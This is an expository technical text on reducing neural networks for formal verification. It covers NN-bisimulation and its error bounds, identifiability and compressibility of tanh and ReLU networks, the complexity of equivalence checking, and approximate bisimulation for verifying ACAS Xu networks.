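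The theorem that MinNN returns the coarsest NN-bisimulation is still correct, because the definition allows input neurons to share a class, but a verifier needs a different partition.

Starting with one class per input neuron fixes this, because MinNN never merges classes. Starting with one class per output neuron likewise keeps the outputs separate. The proof then shows that the result is the coarsest NN-bisimulation in which each input and output neuron has its own class.

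### One pass through the layers

Prabhakar bounds the running time of MinNN by O(n̂(m + n log n)), where n is the number of neurons, m the number of edges and n̂ the number of neurons in the reduced network. Finding a class to split takes O(m) time, because the algorithm may have to compute every pre-sum. Splitting it takes up to O(m + n log n), including the sorting. Every split adds at least one class, and the algorithm ends with n̂ classes, so there are at most n̂ splits.

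This bound is largest when the network hardly shrinks. For example, ten fully connected layers of 1,000 neurons each have 10,000 neurons and 9 million edges. If no neurons merge, n̂ · m is 90 billion.

Processing the layers in order avoids the repeated searches, because the classes of a layer depend only on its own activation functions and biases, its incoming weights, and the classes of the layer before. Once the classes of one layer are final, we can compute the pre-sums of every neuron in the next layer and put two neurons in the same class exactly when their activation functions, biases and lists of pre-sums all match.

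Induction over the layers shows that the result is still the coarsest. Suppose the classes computed for one layer are as coarse as possible, and take any NN-bisimulation that keeps the inputs separate. Each computed class in that layer is then a union of the bisimulation's classes. If the bisimulation merges two neurons in the next layer, they have equal pre-sums from each of its classes. These add up to equal pre-sums from each computed class, so the pass merges the two neurons as well.

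The pass reads each edge once, and a neuron has no more non-zero pre-sums than incoming edges, so grouping the lists with a hash table takes expected time O(m + n). This doesn't contradict the n log n lower bound, because the systems used to prove that bound contain cycles. In a Markov chain with cycles, splitting one class can force a split in another that the algorithm has already processed. A feedforward network can be processed in an order that avoids this.

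The simple round-by-round method for chains is a pass of this kind. If all input neurons of the linear network for value iteration are in one class, the first layer after the input splits into target states and all others, and each later layer groups states by their post-sums to the classes of the layer before. The classes in layer k are therefore the classes that partition refinement produces after k rounds, counting the split by label as the first. When two successive layers have the same classes, the refinement of the chain is complete.

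Rounding can make equal sums of weights unequal when a computer stores the weights. If two neurons have incoming weights (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0), both sums are 0.3. But standard binary floating-point numbers cannot represent 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 exactly, and the stored values no longer add up to the same total. A program that requires exact equality would therefore keep the two neurons separate.

One pass over a network needs about as many additions as running the network on a single input, plus the time to group the neurons. Computing the quotient of a chain can take more time than it saves, but for networks this time is negligible compared with verification, which may take exponential time, so the benefit depends on how many neurons the pass can merge.

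## Equivalent networks that NN-bisimulation misses

NN-bisimulation merges neurons only if their weights, biases and activation functions match. Two networks are functionally equivalent if they have the same input-output function, whatever their weights. A network is losslessly compressible if a functionally equivalent network with fewer hidden neurons exists. Matching neurons are sufficient for lossless compression but not necessary, as these networks with one input and two hidden neurons show:

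| redundancy | network | smaller equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| outgoing weight of zero | tanh(x) + 0 · tanh(3x) | tanh(x) |
| constant neuron | tanh(x) + 2 · tanh(0 · x + 1) | tanh(x) + 1.52 |
| opposite signs | 3 · tanh(x) + tanh(−x) | 2 · tanh(x) |
| rescaled ReLU | ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x) | 3 · ReLU(x) |
| ReLU that never changes sign for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(2x + 3) | ReLU(3x + 4) |

With a single hidden layer, NN-bisimulation merges only duplicate neurons. The two hidden neurons in every row have different incoming weights or biases, so it leaves all five networks unchanged. The useless neuron in the first row stays because NN-bisimulation's conditions do not involve outgoing weights. The last replacement is correct only on a restricted set of inputs. At x = −1.2, which is outside that set, the original network gives 0.6 and the smaller one 0.4.

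### The complete list for one hidden tanh layer

For tanh networks with one hidden layer, we know every source of redundancy. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that such a network is losslessly compressible if and only if it meets at least one of four conditions, which Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, lists as follows:

1. A neuron's outgoing weights are all zero.
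2. A neuron's incoming weights are all zero.
3. Two neurons have the same incoming weights and the same bias.
4. One neuron's incoming weights and bias are the negatives of another's.

NN-bisimulation detects only the third. If a network meets none of the conditions, any equivalent network of the same size differs from it only in the order and signs of its neurons. (Flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights changes nothing, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).)

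The one-input case has a short proof using complex numbers. The function tanh(bx + c) has poles, points where it becomes infinite, wherever bx + c is an odd multiple of iπ/2. These poles lie on the vertical line through −c/b in the complex plane, the nearest at distance π/(2|b|) from the real axis. Suppose that a weighted sum of such functions and a constant is 0 for every x, that no b is 0, and that no two pairs (b, c) are equal or opposite. On each vertical line, the function with the largest |b| has a pole closer to the real axis than any pole of the others. No other term can cancel this pole, so the function's coefficient must be 0. Removing the function and repeating the argument shows that all the coefficients are 0.

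If a network meets none of the four conditions, subtracting any equivalent network from it gives a function that is 0 everywhere. Each hidden neuron of the first network must therefore have a counterpart in the second with equal or opposite weight and bias, since otherwise its outgoing weight would be 0. So the second network has at least as many hidden neurons as the first.

Farrugia-Roberts turns the conditions into an algorithm that finds the smallest equivalent network with one hidden layer. It moves constant neurons into the output bias, flips signs so that opposite neurons become duplicates, merges the duplicates, and removes any merged neuron whose outgoing weight is zero. This takes O(h log h) time for h hidden neurons. In the network 3 · tanh(x) − 2 · tanh(x) + tanh(−x), for example, the combined outgoing weight is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, so the smallest equivalent network has no hidden neurons.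 NN-bisimulation would merge only the first two neurons and leave tanh(x) + tanh(−x).

Almost all choices of weights meet none of the conditions, so a network with random weights is almost never compressible. But trained weights are not random, as Farrugia-Roberts points out, and a trained network may be close to a compressible one. Closeness is much harder to check, because it is NP-complete to decide whether changing each weight and bias by at most ε can make a network compressible to a given number of hidden neurons.

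### Deeper networks and identities of the activation function

Identifiability research studies how far a function determines the network that computes it. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* answers this question for tanh networks of any depth, assuming that all weights and biases are non-zero, that the biases within a layer differ in absolute value, and that certain ratios of weights are not simple fractions. If two such networks compute the same function, they have the same number of layers and the same number of neurons in each layer, and can differ only in the order and signs of their neurons. Random weights satisfy these assumptions with probability 1, but a network with even one missing connection does not.

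Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, looked for weaker assumptions. They call two neurons in a layer clones if their biases and incoming weights are equal. Clones make the weights ambiguous under any activation function, because only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. They constructed activation functions, which can be arbitrarily close to tanh, for which two networks compute the same function only if they are identical up to the order of their neurons, provided that neither network has clones or neurons whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero.

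The coarsest NN-bisimulation leaves no clones. So if a network uses these special activation functions and has a single, non-constant output, we can find the smallest equivalent network by alternating NN-bisimulation with the removal of neurons whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero. The other reductions that NN-bisimulation misses therefore depend on the activation function.

For tanh, the extra redundancy comes from the identity tanh(t) + tanh(−t) = 0. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020) proved in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* that this identity and the merging or splitting of clones are the only sources of equivalence between tanh networks, apart from neurons that do not affect the output. The result holds for any depth and connection pattern, and it settled a problem that Charles Fefferman had posed.

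Other activation functions satisfy more complicated identities. The clipped ReLU, ρ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), satisfies

ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1)

so two neurons can replace one, and repeating this gives ever larger networks with the same function. NN-bisimulation can't undo the replacement, because the two new neurons have different biases.

### Hidden redundancy in ReLU networks

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, almost all choices of weights are unique up to the order of the neurons and positive rescaling, which multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. A network is identifiable if these changes give all the equivalent networks of the same shape. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, study two hidden layers, the first of which has at least two neurons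 and is no wider than the input. Leaving aside exceptional weights, they prove that such a network fails to be identifiable in exactly three cases:

- Some neuron in the second hidden layer has a negative bias and only negative incoming weights, so it is never active.
- Some neuron in that layer has a positive bias and only positive incoming weights, so it is always active and behaves linearly.
- One first-layer neuron has positive weights to the whole second layer, and all other weights and biases of the second layer are negative.

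The last case is the least obvious. Here is an example:

q = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1 )

q′ = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ + 1) − ReLU(x₂) − 2 )

If x₁ ≥ 0, both outer sums are x₁ − ReLU(x₂) − 1. If x₁ < 0, both sums are negative, so q and q′ are both 0. Therefore q and q′ are equal on every input, although their first-layer neurons, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + 1), are different functions. NN-bisimulation cannot merge any of the five hidden neurons in a network with output q + q′, but the equivalent network with output 2q needs only three.

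An identifiable network has no smaller equivalent with the same number of layers. If it had one, we could pad the smaller network to the original size with neurons that have arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, and most of the padded networks would not be reorderings or rescalings of the original. Gegenfurtner and colleagues also give bounds implying that, with ten neurons in each hidden layer and at least ten inputs, between 99.0% and 99.5% of weight settings within a ball around zero are identifiable. Lossless compression of networks of this shape thus depends on regularities that training or design has introduced.

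In deeper networks, examining only two layers at a time can miss redundancy. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct three successive layers in which each neighbouring pair is identifiable but the three together are not.

### The complexity of deciding equivalence

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that deciding whether two ReLU networks are equivalent takes polynomial time for one hidden layer and is coNP-complete for any fixed number of two or more hidden layers. In the coNP-complete cases, evidence that two networks differ is easy to check, but no known method can always prove equivalence in polynomial time.

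The proof starts by subtracting one network from the other. A single network can compute the difference, so the two networks are equivalent exactly when this network outputs 0 on every input. With one hidden layer, an efficient algorithm checks whether the difference is a linear function plus a constant. If it is, evaluating it at n + 1 suitable points, where n is the number of inputs, shows whether it is 0 everywhere.

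For two hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues translate a logical formula into a network. The formula has n variables that can be true (1) or false (0), and it consists of clauses, each of which requires at least one of its literals (variables or negated variables) to be true. The network computes

f(x) = ReLU( T(x) + ε − Σ ReLU(1 − tᵢ(x)) )

where ε = 1/(n + 1) and the sum runs over the clauses. The function tᵢ adds xⱼ for each plain variable in clause i and 1 − xⱼ for each negated one, so it counts the true literals when every input is 0 or 1. The function T, which the first hidden layer can also compute, is 0 at these points and negative elsewhere.

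If an assignment satisfies the formula, every term of the sum is 0 and f = ε. Near an assignment that violates a clause, that clause's term is at least ε, so f is zero. Farther from the 0/1 points, T is at most −ε, so f is zero there too. The network therefore computes the zero function exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

This also limits what any reduction method can do. A method that always found the smallest equivalent network could be used to test whether a network computes the zero function, because that function needs no working hidden neurons. Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time method must therefore miss some smaller equivalents, including NN-bisimulation, which takes roughly linear time.

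The hard networks in this proof have more neurons in the first hidden layer than inputs. If the first of two hidden layers is no wider than the input, Gegenfurtner and colleagues can test equivalence in polynomial time, except for special weights. Having few inputs helps only to a limited extent. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows, under a standard complexity assumption, that the time to recognise the zero function must grow roughly as the network's size raised to a power proportional to the number of inputs. The problem also remains hard when small differences are allowed. According to *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021), proving that the outputs of two ReLU networks always differ by less than ε is coNP-complete.

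### Neurons that never change sign on the inputs of interest

Serra, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, require the smaller network to match the original only on a given domain, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Their method finds neurons that are always inactive or always active on that domain. It removes the inactive ones, and it can merge more of the active ones than NN-bisimulation can because they are linear. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are never negative, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) equals ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), so the neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) can be removed and its outgoing weights added to those of the other two.

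Earlier methods solved optimisation problems for each neuron to find the range of its sum. Serra and colleagues instead search for an input that puts as many neurons as possible into a state (active or inactive) they have not yet been seen in. They first run the training data through the network, which quickly rules out many neurons. When no input can produce a new state, all the remaining candidates are stable. The median speed-up over the previous method was 83-fold on MNIST classifiers (handwritten digits) and 183-fold on CIFAR-10 classifiers (small colour photographs).

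Compression was negligible for networks trained without ℓ₁ regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of the weights. When regularisation was as strong as possible without reducing accuracy, the method removed about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections from sufficiently large MNIST networks, and up to 56% of the connections from CIFAR-10 networks. Although the networks were small, with two to five hidden layers of 100 to 800 neurons, some runs exceeded the three-hour limit.

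Weight size was a poor guide to which connections could be removed. Some connections that had no effect on the output had such large weights that pruning the smallest weights first would have kept them until it had removed about 99% of all connections.

The method helps verification less than these percentages suggest, because it keeps the unstable neurons, which are the only ones a verifier has to split on.

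### Merging proportional ReLU neurons

Rescaled neurons can be merged without restricting the inputs. Ressi and colleagues use the identity

ReLU(r · y) = r · ReLU(y) for r > 0

to define proportional exact lumpability. Each hidden neuron s gets a positive scale factor ρ(s). Two neurons s and t in the same layer may share a class if

ρ(s) · b(s) = ρ(t) · b(t)

ρ(s) · PreSum(C, s) = ρ(t) · PreSum(C, t)

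for every class C in the layer before. Input and output neurons stay separate. If all scale factors are 1, this is NN-bisimulation for a layer with a single activation function.

The quotient keeps one representative of each class, along with its bias. The weight from a representative s to a representative t in the next layer is

ρ(s) · Σ W(r, t) / ρ(r)

where the sum runs over the neurons r in the class of s. For ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x), the scale factors are 1 and ½. If ReLU(x) is the representative, its new outgoing weight is 1/1 + 1/½ = 3, which gives the correct result, 3 · ReLU(x).

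### A counterexample with two merged layers

Ressi and colleagues state as a theorem that this quotient always computes the same function as the original network. That is true if only one layer has mergers, but it can fail with two. Take the network

a = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(2x)

c = ReLU(a)

d = ReLU(b)

y = c + d

For x ≥ 0, c = x and d = 2x, so y = 3x. Neurons a and b can share a class with scale factors 1 and ½. Neuron c receives weights 1 and 0 from a and b, and d receives weights 0 and 1. Both pre-sums over this class are 1, so the definition also puts c and d in one class, with equal scale factors.

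Let a and c be the representatives. The weight from a to c in the quotient is 1/1 + 0/½ = 1, and the weight from c to the output is 1 + 1 = 2, so the quotient computes 2x. If d represents the second class instead, the weight from a is 0/1 + 1/½ = 2, and the quotient computes 4x. Choosing b rather than a changes neither result, so no choice of representatives gives 3x.

The error is in the condition on pre-sums, which adds the weights from a and b as if the two neurons had equal values, although b's value is always twice a's. The formula for the quotient's weights corrects for this, but the condition for merging does not. The proof repeatedly applies a correct result about merging one layer, but does not show that the later layers still meet the condition after the earlier mergers.

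The repair is to divide each weight by the scale factor of the neuron it comes from before summing:

ρ(s) · Σ W(r, s) / ρ(r) = ρ(t) · Σ W(r, t) / ρ(r)

where both sums run over the neurons r in C. In the example, the corrected sums are 1 for c and 2 for d, so their scale factors must be 1 and ½. The two neurons can still merge. The weight from a to c is 1 as before, but the weight from c to the output is now 1/1 + 1/½ = 3, and the quotient computes 3x.

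The corrected condition works for any number of layers. Rescaling every hidden neuron by its scale factor leaves the input-output function unchanged and turns the corrected condition into ordinary NN-bisimulation on the rescaled network, so Prabhakar's theorem applies. The quotient of the rescaled network differs from the quotient above only by another positive rescaling.

Ressi and colleagues' published algorithm also compares uncorrected sums. It computes scale factors as ratios of biases, which doesn't work when a bias is zero. A pass through the layers can avoid both problems. For each neuron, it computes the corrected sums from the classes in the previous layer, divides them and the bias by the largest absolute value among them, and groups neurons with identical results. If all these numbers are zero, the neuron always outputs 0 and can be removed.

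### Linear combinations and conflicting signs

A neuron whose incoming weights and bias are a linear combination of those of several others cannot, in general, be removed by transferring its outgoing weights to them, because ReLU does not commute with addition. For example, replacing ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) gives the wrong value when x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, as does merging by post-sums. Negative coefficients can cause errors even when the signs agree. On the input (1, 2), ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is 0 but ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) is −1.

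Ressi and colleagues tested such replacements on three small networks: a convolutional classifier and an autoencoder for MNIST digits, and a network that predicts whether a house costs more than the median. They created the redundancy by hand. In one version of the classifier, for example, they trained the network, kept the incoming weights of 32 neurons in a layer of 128, and overwrote those of the other 96 with random linear combinations of the 32. They then froze this layer and retrained the rest before removing neurons. This avoided searching for linear combinations in a trained network, which they describe as NP-complete.

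When Ressi and colleagues forced all weights in the layer to be positive, removing the redundant neurons caused no loss, as the mathematics predicts. The layer receives non-negative values from the ReLU neurons before it, so positive weights keep its neurons active (as long as negative biases don't interfere) and the layer behaves linearly. Ressi and colleagues acknowledge that such a layer lacks the nonlinearity a network needs for learning.

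In the autoencoder, which compresses an image to 16 numbers and then reconstructs it, the method reduced a layer of 128 neurons to 16. The network shrank by about 44%, from 205,856 parameters to 116,144. Almost all of the removed parameters were on connections between this layer and the 784 output pixels.

Ressi and colleagues also added random errors of up to 5%, 10% or 15% of the average weight to the linear combinations. The classifier's accuracy then fell as they removed more neurons, but it fell less when each removed neuron was a combination of many others. With both positive and negative weights, accuracy collapsed quickly in the classifier and the house-price network even though the combinations were exact, and the autoencoder's reconstructions deteriorated in the same way. Because the redundancy was artificial, these experiments measure the damage from removing it, not how much redundancy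 ordinary training produces.

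## Approximate bisimulation and bounds on the error

Two neurons in a trained network almost never match exactly. In the first hidden layer of a classifier for 28 × 28 images, they would need the same 784 incoming weights and the same bias. Training usually starts from random weights, because neurons that start out identical tend to stay identical, and later updates would not be expected to make two weights exactly equal. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (Chau, Křetínský and Mohr, 2023) considers a weaker requirement, that the values of one neuron equal a linear combination of the values of others, and finds that even this "virtually never holds for real-world neural networks".

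### Merging neurons that nearly match

Prabhakar therefore relaxes the definition to δ-NN-bisimulation, for a number δ ≥ 0. Neurons of the same class still need the same activation function, but their biases and their pre-sums from each class in the previous layer may differ by up to δ. With δ = 0 this is NN-bisimulation. Checking a given partition still takes time proportional to the number of edges, but finding a good partition becomes harder because being within δ is not transitive.

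Prabhakar's example shows that a network may have no coarsest δ-NN-bisimulation. The network has one input, three hidden neurons and one output, with δ = 0.2. The first two hidden neurons receive weights of 0.8 and 1.0, and the third receives a weight within 0.2 of the second's but not of the first's, say 1.2. The second neuron can merge with either the first or the third. Neither of the resulting partitions is coarser than the other, and any partition coarser than both would have to merge all three neurons. That merge is not permitted, because 0.8 and 1.2 differ by more than δ.

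The quotient is no longer unique either, even for a fixed partition, because members of a class now offer different weights to choose from. Suppose that the three neurons are ReLU units with outgoing weights of 1. For x ≥ 0 the possible networks are:

| merged neurons | incoming weight of the merged neuron | output |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 3x |
| first and second | 0.8 | 2.8x |
| first and second | 1.0 | 3.2x |
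| second and third | 1.0 | 2.8x |
| second and third | 1.2 | 3.2x |

Prabhakar's construction always copies one member's weight. Using the midpoint 0.9 instead would give the first pair an output of 1.8x + 1.2x = 3x, which is exact here because the outgoing weights are equal.

Partition refinement depends on splits that every valid partition has to respect, so it doesn't carry over. One way to restore uniqueness is to merge everything that a chain of small differences connects. *A Foundational Theory of Quantitative Abstraction* (Anwer, López-Rubio and colleagues, 2025) builds classes of states this way for probabilistic systems. But the two ends of a chain can be far apart. The three neurons above would form one class with a spread of 0.4, and a longer chain could have any spread. Prabhakar leaves heuristics for choosing among δ-NN-bisimulations to future work.

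### How the error grows from layer to layer

Let v(s) be the value of neuron s in the original network and v̂_C the value of class C in the quotient. Suppose that in one layer v̂_C differs from v(s) by at most ε for every s in C. Now take a neuron s′ in the next layer. Its class in the quotient may have copied its weights and bias from other members, so the quotient computes the sum

Σ (PreSum(C, s′) + δ_C) · v̂_C + b(s′) + δ′

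where δ_C and δ′ lie between −δ and δ. Subtracting the original sum for s′ leaves three kinds of error:

Σ W(s, s′)(v̂_C − v(s)) + Σ δ_C · v̂_C + δ′

The first sum is over the neurons s of the earlier layer, where C is the class of s, and the second is over the classes. Let n be the largest number of neurons in a layer, w the largest absolute weight, m the largest number of classes in a layer, and V a bound on the absolute values of the neurons. Then the three parts are at most nwε, mVδ and δ.

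The activation function comes last. Let λ be its Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two numbers. For ReLU and tanh, λ = 1. The new error is therefore at most

ε′ = aε + b, with a = λnw and b = λ(mV + 1)δ

Here a is the factor by which a layer can amplify the error it receives, and b (not the bias b(s′)) is the error it adds.

To combine the layers, Prabhakar doubles the error before passing it on. If v̂_C is within ε of every member of C, two members may differ from each other by 2ε, and the proof uses this larger number in the next layer. Starting from an error of 0, the bounds are b after one layer, (2a + 1)b after two, and after k layers

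((2a)ᵏ⁻¹ + … + 2a + 1) · b = [(2a)ᵏ − 1]b / (2a − 1)

Chau and colleagues read (2/a)ᵏ in the preprint as a typo for (2a)ᵏ. They must be right, because the previous line of the proof has (2a)ⁱ, and the printed formula would give a negative bound for a = 10, b > 0 and k = 3.

The doubling is unnecessary because the one-layer calculation uses only the distance between v̂_C and each member, not the distance between two members. The same argument therefore gives the smaller bound (aᵏ − 1)b / (a − 1).

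Prabhakar's theorem also allows merged inputs with slightly different values, but its proof starts from an error of 0, so the bound is correct only if merged inputs are equal. This condition always holds when each input has its own class.

### Two steps in the proof

For V, Prabhakar uses L · ‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the largest absolute input value and L is a Lipschitz constant that covers the network's layers. But a Lipschitz constant limits how much values change between two inputs, not how large they are. With biases, a network can have large values even when the input is 0. Take

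p = ReLU(x + 100)

c = ReLU(p)

d = ReLU(1.01p)

y = c + d

Neurons c and d can merge with δ = 0.01. At x = 0 the original output is 100 + 101 = 201. If the merged neuron copies the weight of c, the quotient's output is 200, so the error is 1. For the theorem's bound, a = 2 · 1.01 = 2.02, and b = 0.01 because ‖v‖ = 0. With k = 3 the bound is about 0.21, which is less than the actual error.

The simplest repair is to compute V directly, for example by propagating intervals through the original network. This also removes two drawbacks of Prabhakar's bound that Chau and colleagues point out. The bound depends on one specific input, whereas intervals cover a whole input region. It also needs the Lipschitz constant of an entire network, which is hard to compute.

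The other doubtful step is the bound on Σ δ_C · v̂_C. This sum contains the quotient's values, but the proof bounds it with the original network's values. A quotient neuron can exceed V by up to ε. Replacing V with V + ε would be safe but would increase a to λ(nw + mδ).

In fact, the original constants survive. Suppose that v̂_C = V + t with t > 0. Let P be the pre-sum of s′ from C and P̂ the pre-sum that the quotient uses. The contribution of C to the error is

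P̂(V + t) − Σ W(s, s′)v(s) = P̂t + (P̂ − P)V + Σ W(s, s′)(V − v(s))

where s runs over C. Since P̂ is itself a sum of |C| weights, it is at most |C|w in absolute value. Each V − v(s) lies between 0 and ε − t. The three parts are therefore at most |C|wt, δV and |C|w(ε − t), which add up to |C|wε + δV, exactly what the proof needs. The case v̂_C < −V is symmetrical. So this step has a gap but its conclusion is true, while the step with the Lipschitz constant makes the theorem false for some networks with biases.

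### A bound of 215 on values of at most 1

Consider a ReLU network with three layers of 100 neurons, weights of at most 0.1 in absolute value, 50 classes per layer, δ = 0.01 and values of at most 1. Then a = 100 · 0.1 = 10 and b = (50 · 1 + 1) · 0.01 = 0.51.

| after layer | Prabhakar's bound | without the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 10.71 | 5.61 |
| 3 | 214.71 | 56.61 |

An error bound of 215, or even 57, is useless for values that never exceed 1. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, δ would have to be below 0.0000018, even without the doubling. At that tolerance, hardly any more neurons would merge than under exact matching.

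The bound is large because it assumes that every weight has the maximum size and that errors never cancel. If V also bounds the quotient's values, the largest sum of absolute incoming weights for any neuron can replace nw. If every neuron's incoming weights have an average absolute value of 0.03, a falls to 3 and the bound to 13 · 0.51 = 6.63, which is much better but still too large to prove anything.

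Chau and colleagues derive an alternative bound for their own method, based on the measured difference between a neuron and its replacement over a set of inputs. They show that it improves on Prabhakar's bound, but it is also a geometric series in the number of layers, and they describe it as still not very practical. The actual error of a quotient may be far smaller than any of these bounds, so experiments on trained networks are a better guide to how much error δ-merging introduces.

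### Why errors in a Markov chain add up instead of multiplying

In a Markov chain, the corresponding amplification factor is 1. In the linear network for value iteration, the neuron for state s receives the weights P(s, t), which are never negative and sum to at most 1. If every value in one layer is wrong by at most ε, their weighted sum is therefore also wrong by at most ε. No step enlarges the existing error, so if each step adds at most η, the total error after k steps is at most kη.

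In the first dispatcher chain, changing server 3's probability of finishing a job from 0.5 to 0.501 ruled out an exact merger. If we still merge the servers and use 0.5 for both, the quotient gives a probability of 0.75 that the job is done within four steps. In the changed chain, each visit to a server succeeds with probability 0.25 · 0.5 + 0.75 · 0.501 = 0.50075, so the true value is 1 − 0.49925² ≈ 0.75075. The error is 0.00075, within the 0.002 that two server visits could add. In a network with a = 10, four layers that each add 0.001 could produce an error of 1.111.

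Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, compare several ways to make this tolerance precise. The best known is ε-bisimulation. A symmetric relation R on the states is an ε-bisimulation if related states s and t have the same labels and

P(s, A) ≤ P(t, R(A)) + ε

for every set A of states, where R(A) contains all states related to some member of A. Equivalently, one can run two copies of the chain side by side, starting from s and t, so that each step from a related pair leads to another related pair with probability at least 1 − ε. After k steps, the copies have stayed related throughout with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. The probabilities of reaching a given label within k steps therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is at most kε.

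Like δ-NN-bisimulation, this relation isn't transitive. Its tolerances add, so two states that are each within ε of a third are within 2ε of each other. Building a quotient requires an equivalence relation, but Spork and colleagues show that if the relation is required to be transitive, tolerances no longer add in this way, and the relation can even separate two chains that are exactly bisimilar. Deciding whether two chains are related also becomes NP-complete, as it is for ε-perturbed bisimilarity, which relates two chains if small changes to their transition probabilities can make them exactly bisimilar.

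### Bisimilarity distance

A bound of kε is no help for questions without a time limit, since k can grow forever. Bisimilarity distance handles these questions better. It assigns a number d(s, t) between 0 and 1 to each pair of states. If the labels of s and t differ, d(s, t) = 1. Otherwise

d(s, t) = min Σ ω(u, v) · d(u, v)

where the minimum is over all joint distributions ω of the next two states that give each copy its correct transition probabilities. If these equations have several solutions, d is the smallest. It equals the lowest probability, over all such ways of running the two copies together, that their labels ever differ. Any event that depends only on the sequence of labels therefore has probabilities from s and t that differ by at most d(s, t). The distance is 0 exactly when the states are bisimilar.

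For the modified dispatcher chain, let x be the distance between the original dispatcher and its counterpart in the quotient. In each round, the labels differ with probability 0.75 · 0.001 = 0.00075, and both jobs return to the dispatcher with probability 0.49925. So x = 0.00075 + 0.49925x, which gives x ≈ 0.0015. This bound applies to events over any number of steps, such as the job finishing after an even number of server visits. The error stays small because most jobs finish after a few rounds.

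In other chains, a small change in a transition probability can change the distance greatly. Suppose that two states with the same label both loop forever. They are bisimilar, so their distance is 0. If one of them instead moves to "failed" with probability 0.001 at each step, it will eventually fail with probability 1, while the other never fails. The distance is then 1, as it would be for any positive probability of moving to "failed".

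The distance between two bisimilar states can jump when transition probabilities change slightly, which matters when those probabilities are estimates. *Robust bisimilarity* is a stricter relation that rules out such jumps. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for it, which can identify bisimilar states that may be dangerous to merge if the probabilities are imprecise. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2026) proves that the distance between two bisimilar states changes continuously with the transition probabilities if and only if the states are robustly bisimilar.

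A feedforward network with continuous activation functions has no such jumps, because its output on any fixed input changes continuously with the weights. The difficulty is that errors grow with depth.

### Computing the difference between two given networks

A verifier can compute the error for a particular pair of networks instead of bounding it through the weights. In *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, Xiang and Shao (2022) call two networks approximately bisimilar with precision ε if their outputs differ by at most ε on every input in a given region. This relation is between whole networks, whereas δ-NN-bisimulation relates neurons. The smaller network can come from any compression method and need not be a quotient of the original.

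To find ε, they combine the two networks into one that outputs their difference:

1. Both networks receive the same input and run side by side, with no connections between them.
2. If one has fewer layers, extra layers pass its values on unchanged until the other has caught up.
3. A final layer subtracts one output from the other.

Reachability analysis then computes the set of the combined network's possible outputs, or a larger set that contains it. The largest distance from 0 in this set is a valid ε. Unlike the layer-by-layer bound, this method accounts for how errors cancel inside these two networks.

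Xiang and Shao tested the idea on 27 of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and one safety property. They replaced each network's six hidden layers of 50 neurons with two hidden layers of 10. They then enlarged the unsafe set of outputs by ε on all sides. If the small network never reaches the enlarged set, the original never reaches the unsafe set. Adding up their results for each network gives:

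| networks | ε | time on originals | time on small networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 safe, proved through the small network | 0.0013 to 0.0254 | 446 s | 7.2 s |
| 6 safe, left undecided | 0.0369 to 0.1838 | 1,783 s | 4.2 s |
| 3 unsafe, left undecided | 0.0018 to 0.0067 | 9 s | 1.7 s |

Among the safe networks, a single threshold on ε separates all the successes from all the failures. The failures include the five networks that took longest to verify directly, where the method would have been most useful.

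Xiang and Shao write that the total time fell significantly, even though the nine undecided networks still needed direct verification. By their timings, it fell from 2,238 seconds to about 1,805, or 19%. These figures exclude the time to compute ε, which they don't list. That computation analyses a combined network that contains the whole original, so it may well take longer than verifying one property directly. The approach makes more sense if many properties concern the same input region, because the same ε can be used for all of them.

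Later work aims to reduce ε. In *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2024) compute the largest difference between the two networks' outputs and use it to shift the small network's training targets. They then retrain the network and repeat the process until the difference is acceptable or time runs out. They warn that the reachable set may split into exponentially many pieces, because each unstable ReLU unit can divide it again. In *Approximate Bisimulation Relation Restoration for Neural Networks Based On Knowledge Distillation*, Chen, Mo and colleagues reduce the error by distillation, training the small network to imitate the large one's outputs.

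The error bound ε lets a safety proof for the reduced network carry over to the original, but it can be computed only once the reduced network exists. Other methods construct the reduced network so that its possible outputs include all those of the original.

### Controllers in a feedback loop

Many of the networks that most need verification are controllers. A controller repeatedly reads the state of a physical system and chooses an action that changes it. If we replace the controller with one that is ε-close to it, the two controllers receive the same input only at the first step. After that, the states of their systems differ slightly, and ε-closeness no longer bounds the difference between the controllers' actions because it compares outputs only on equal inputs.

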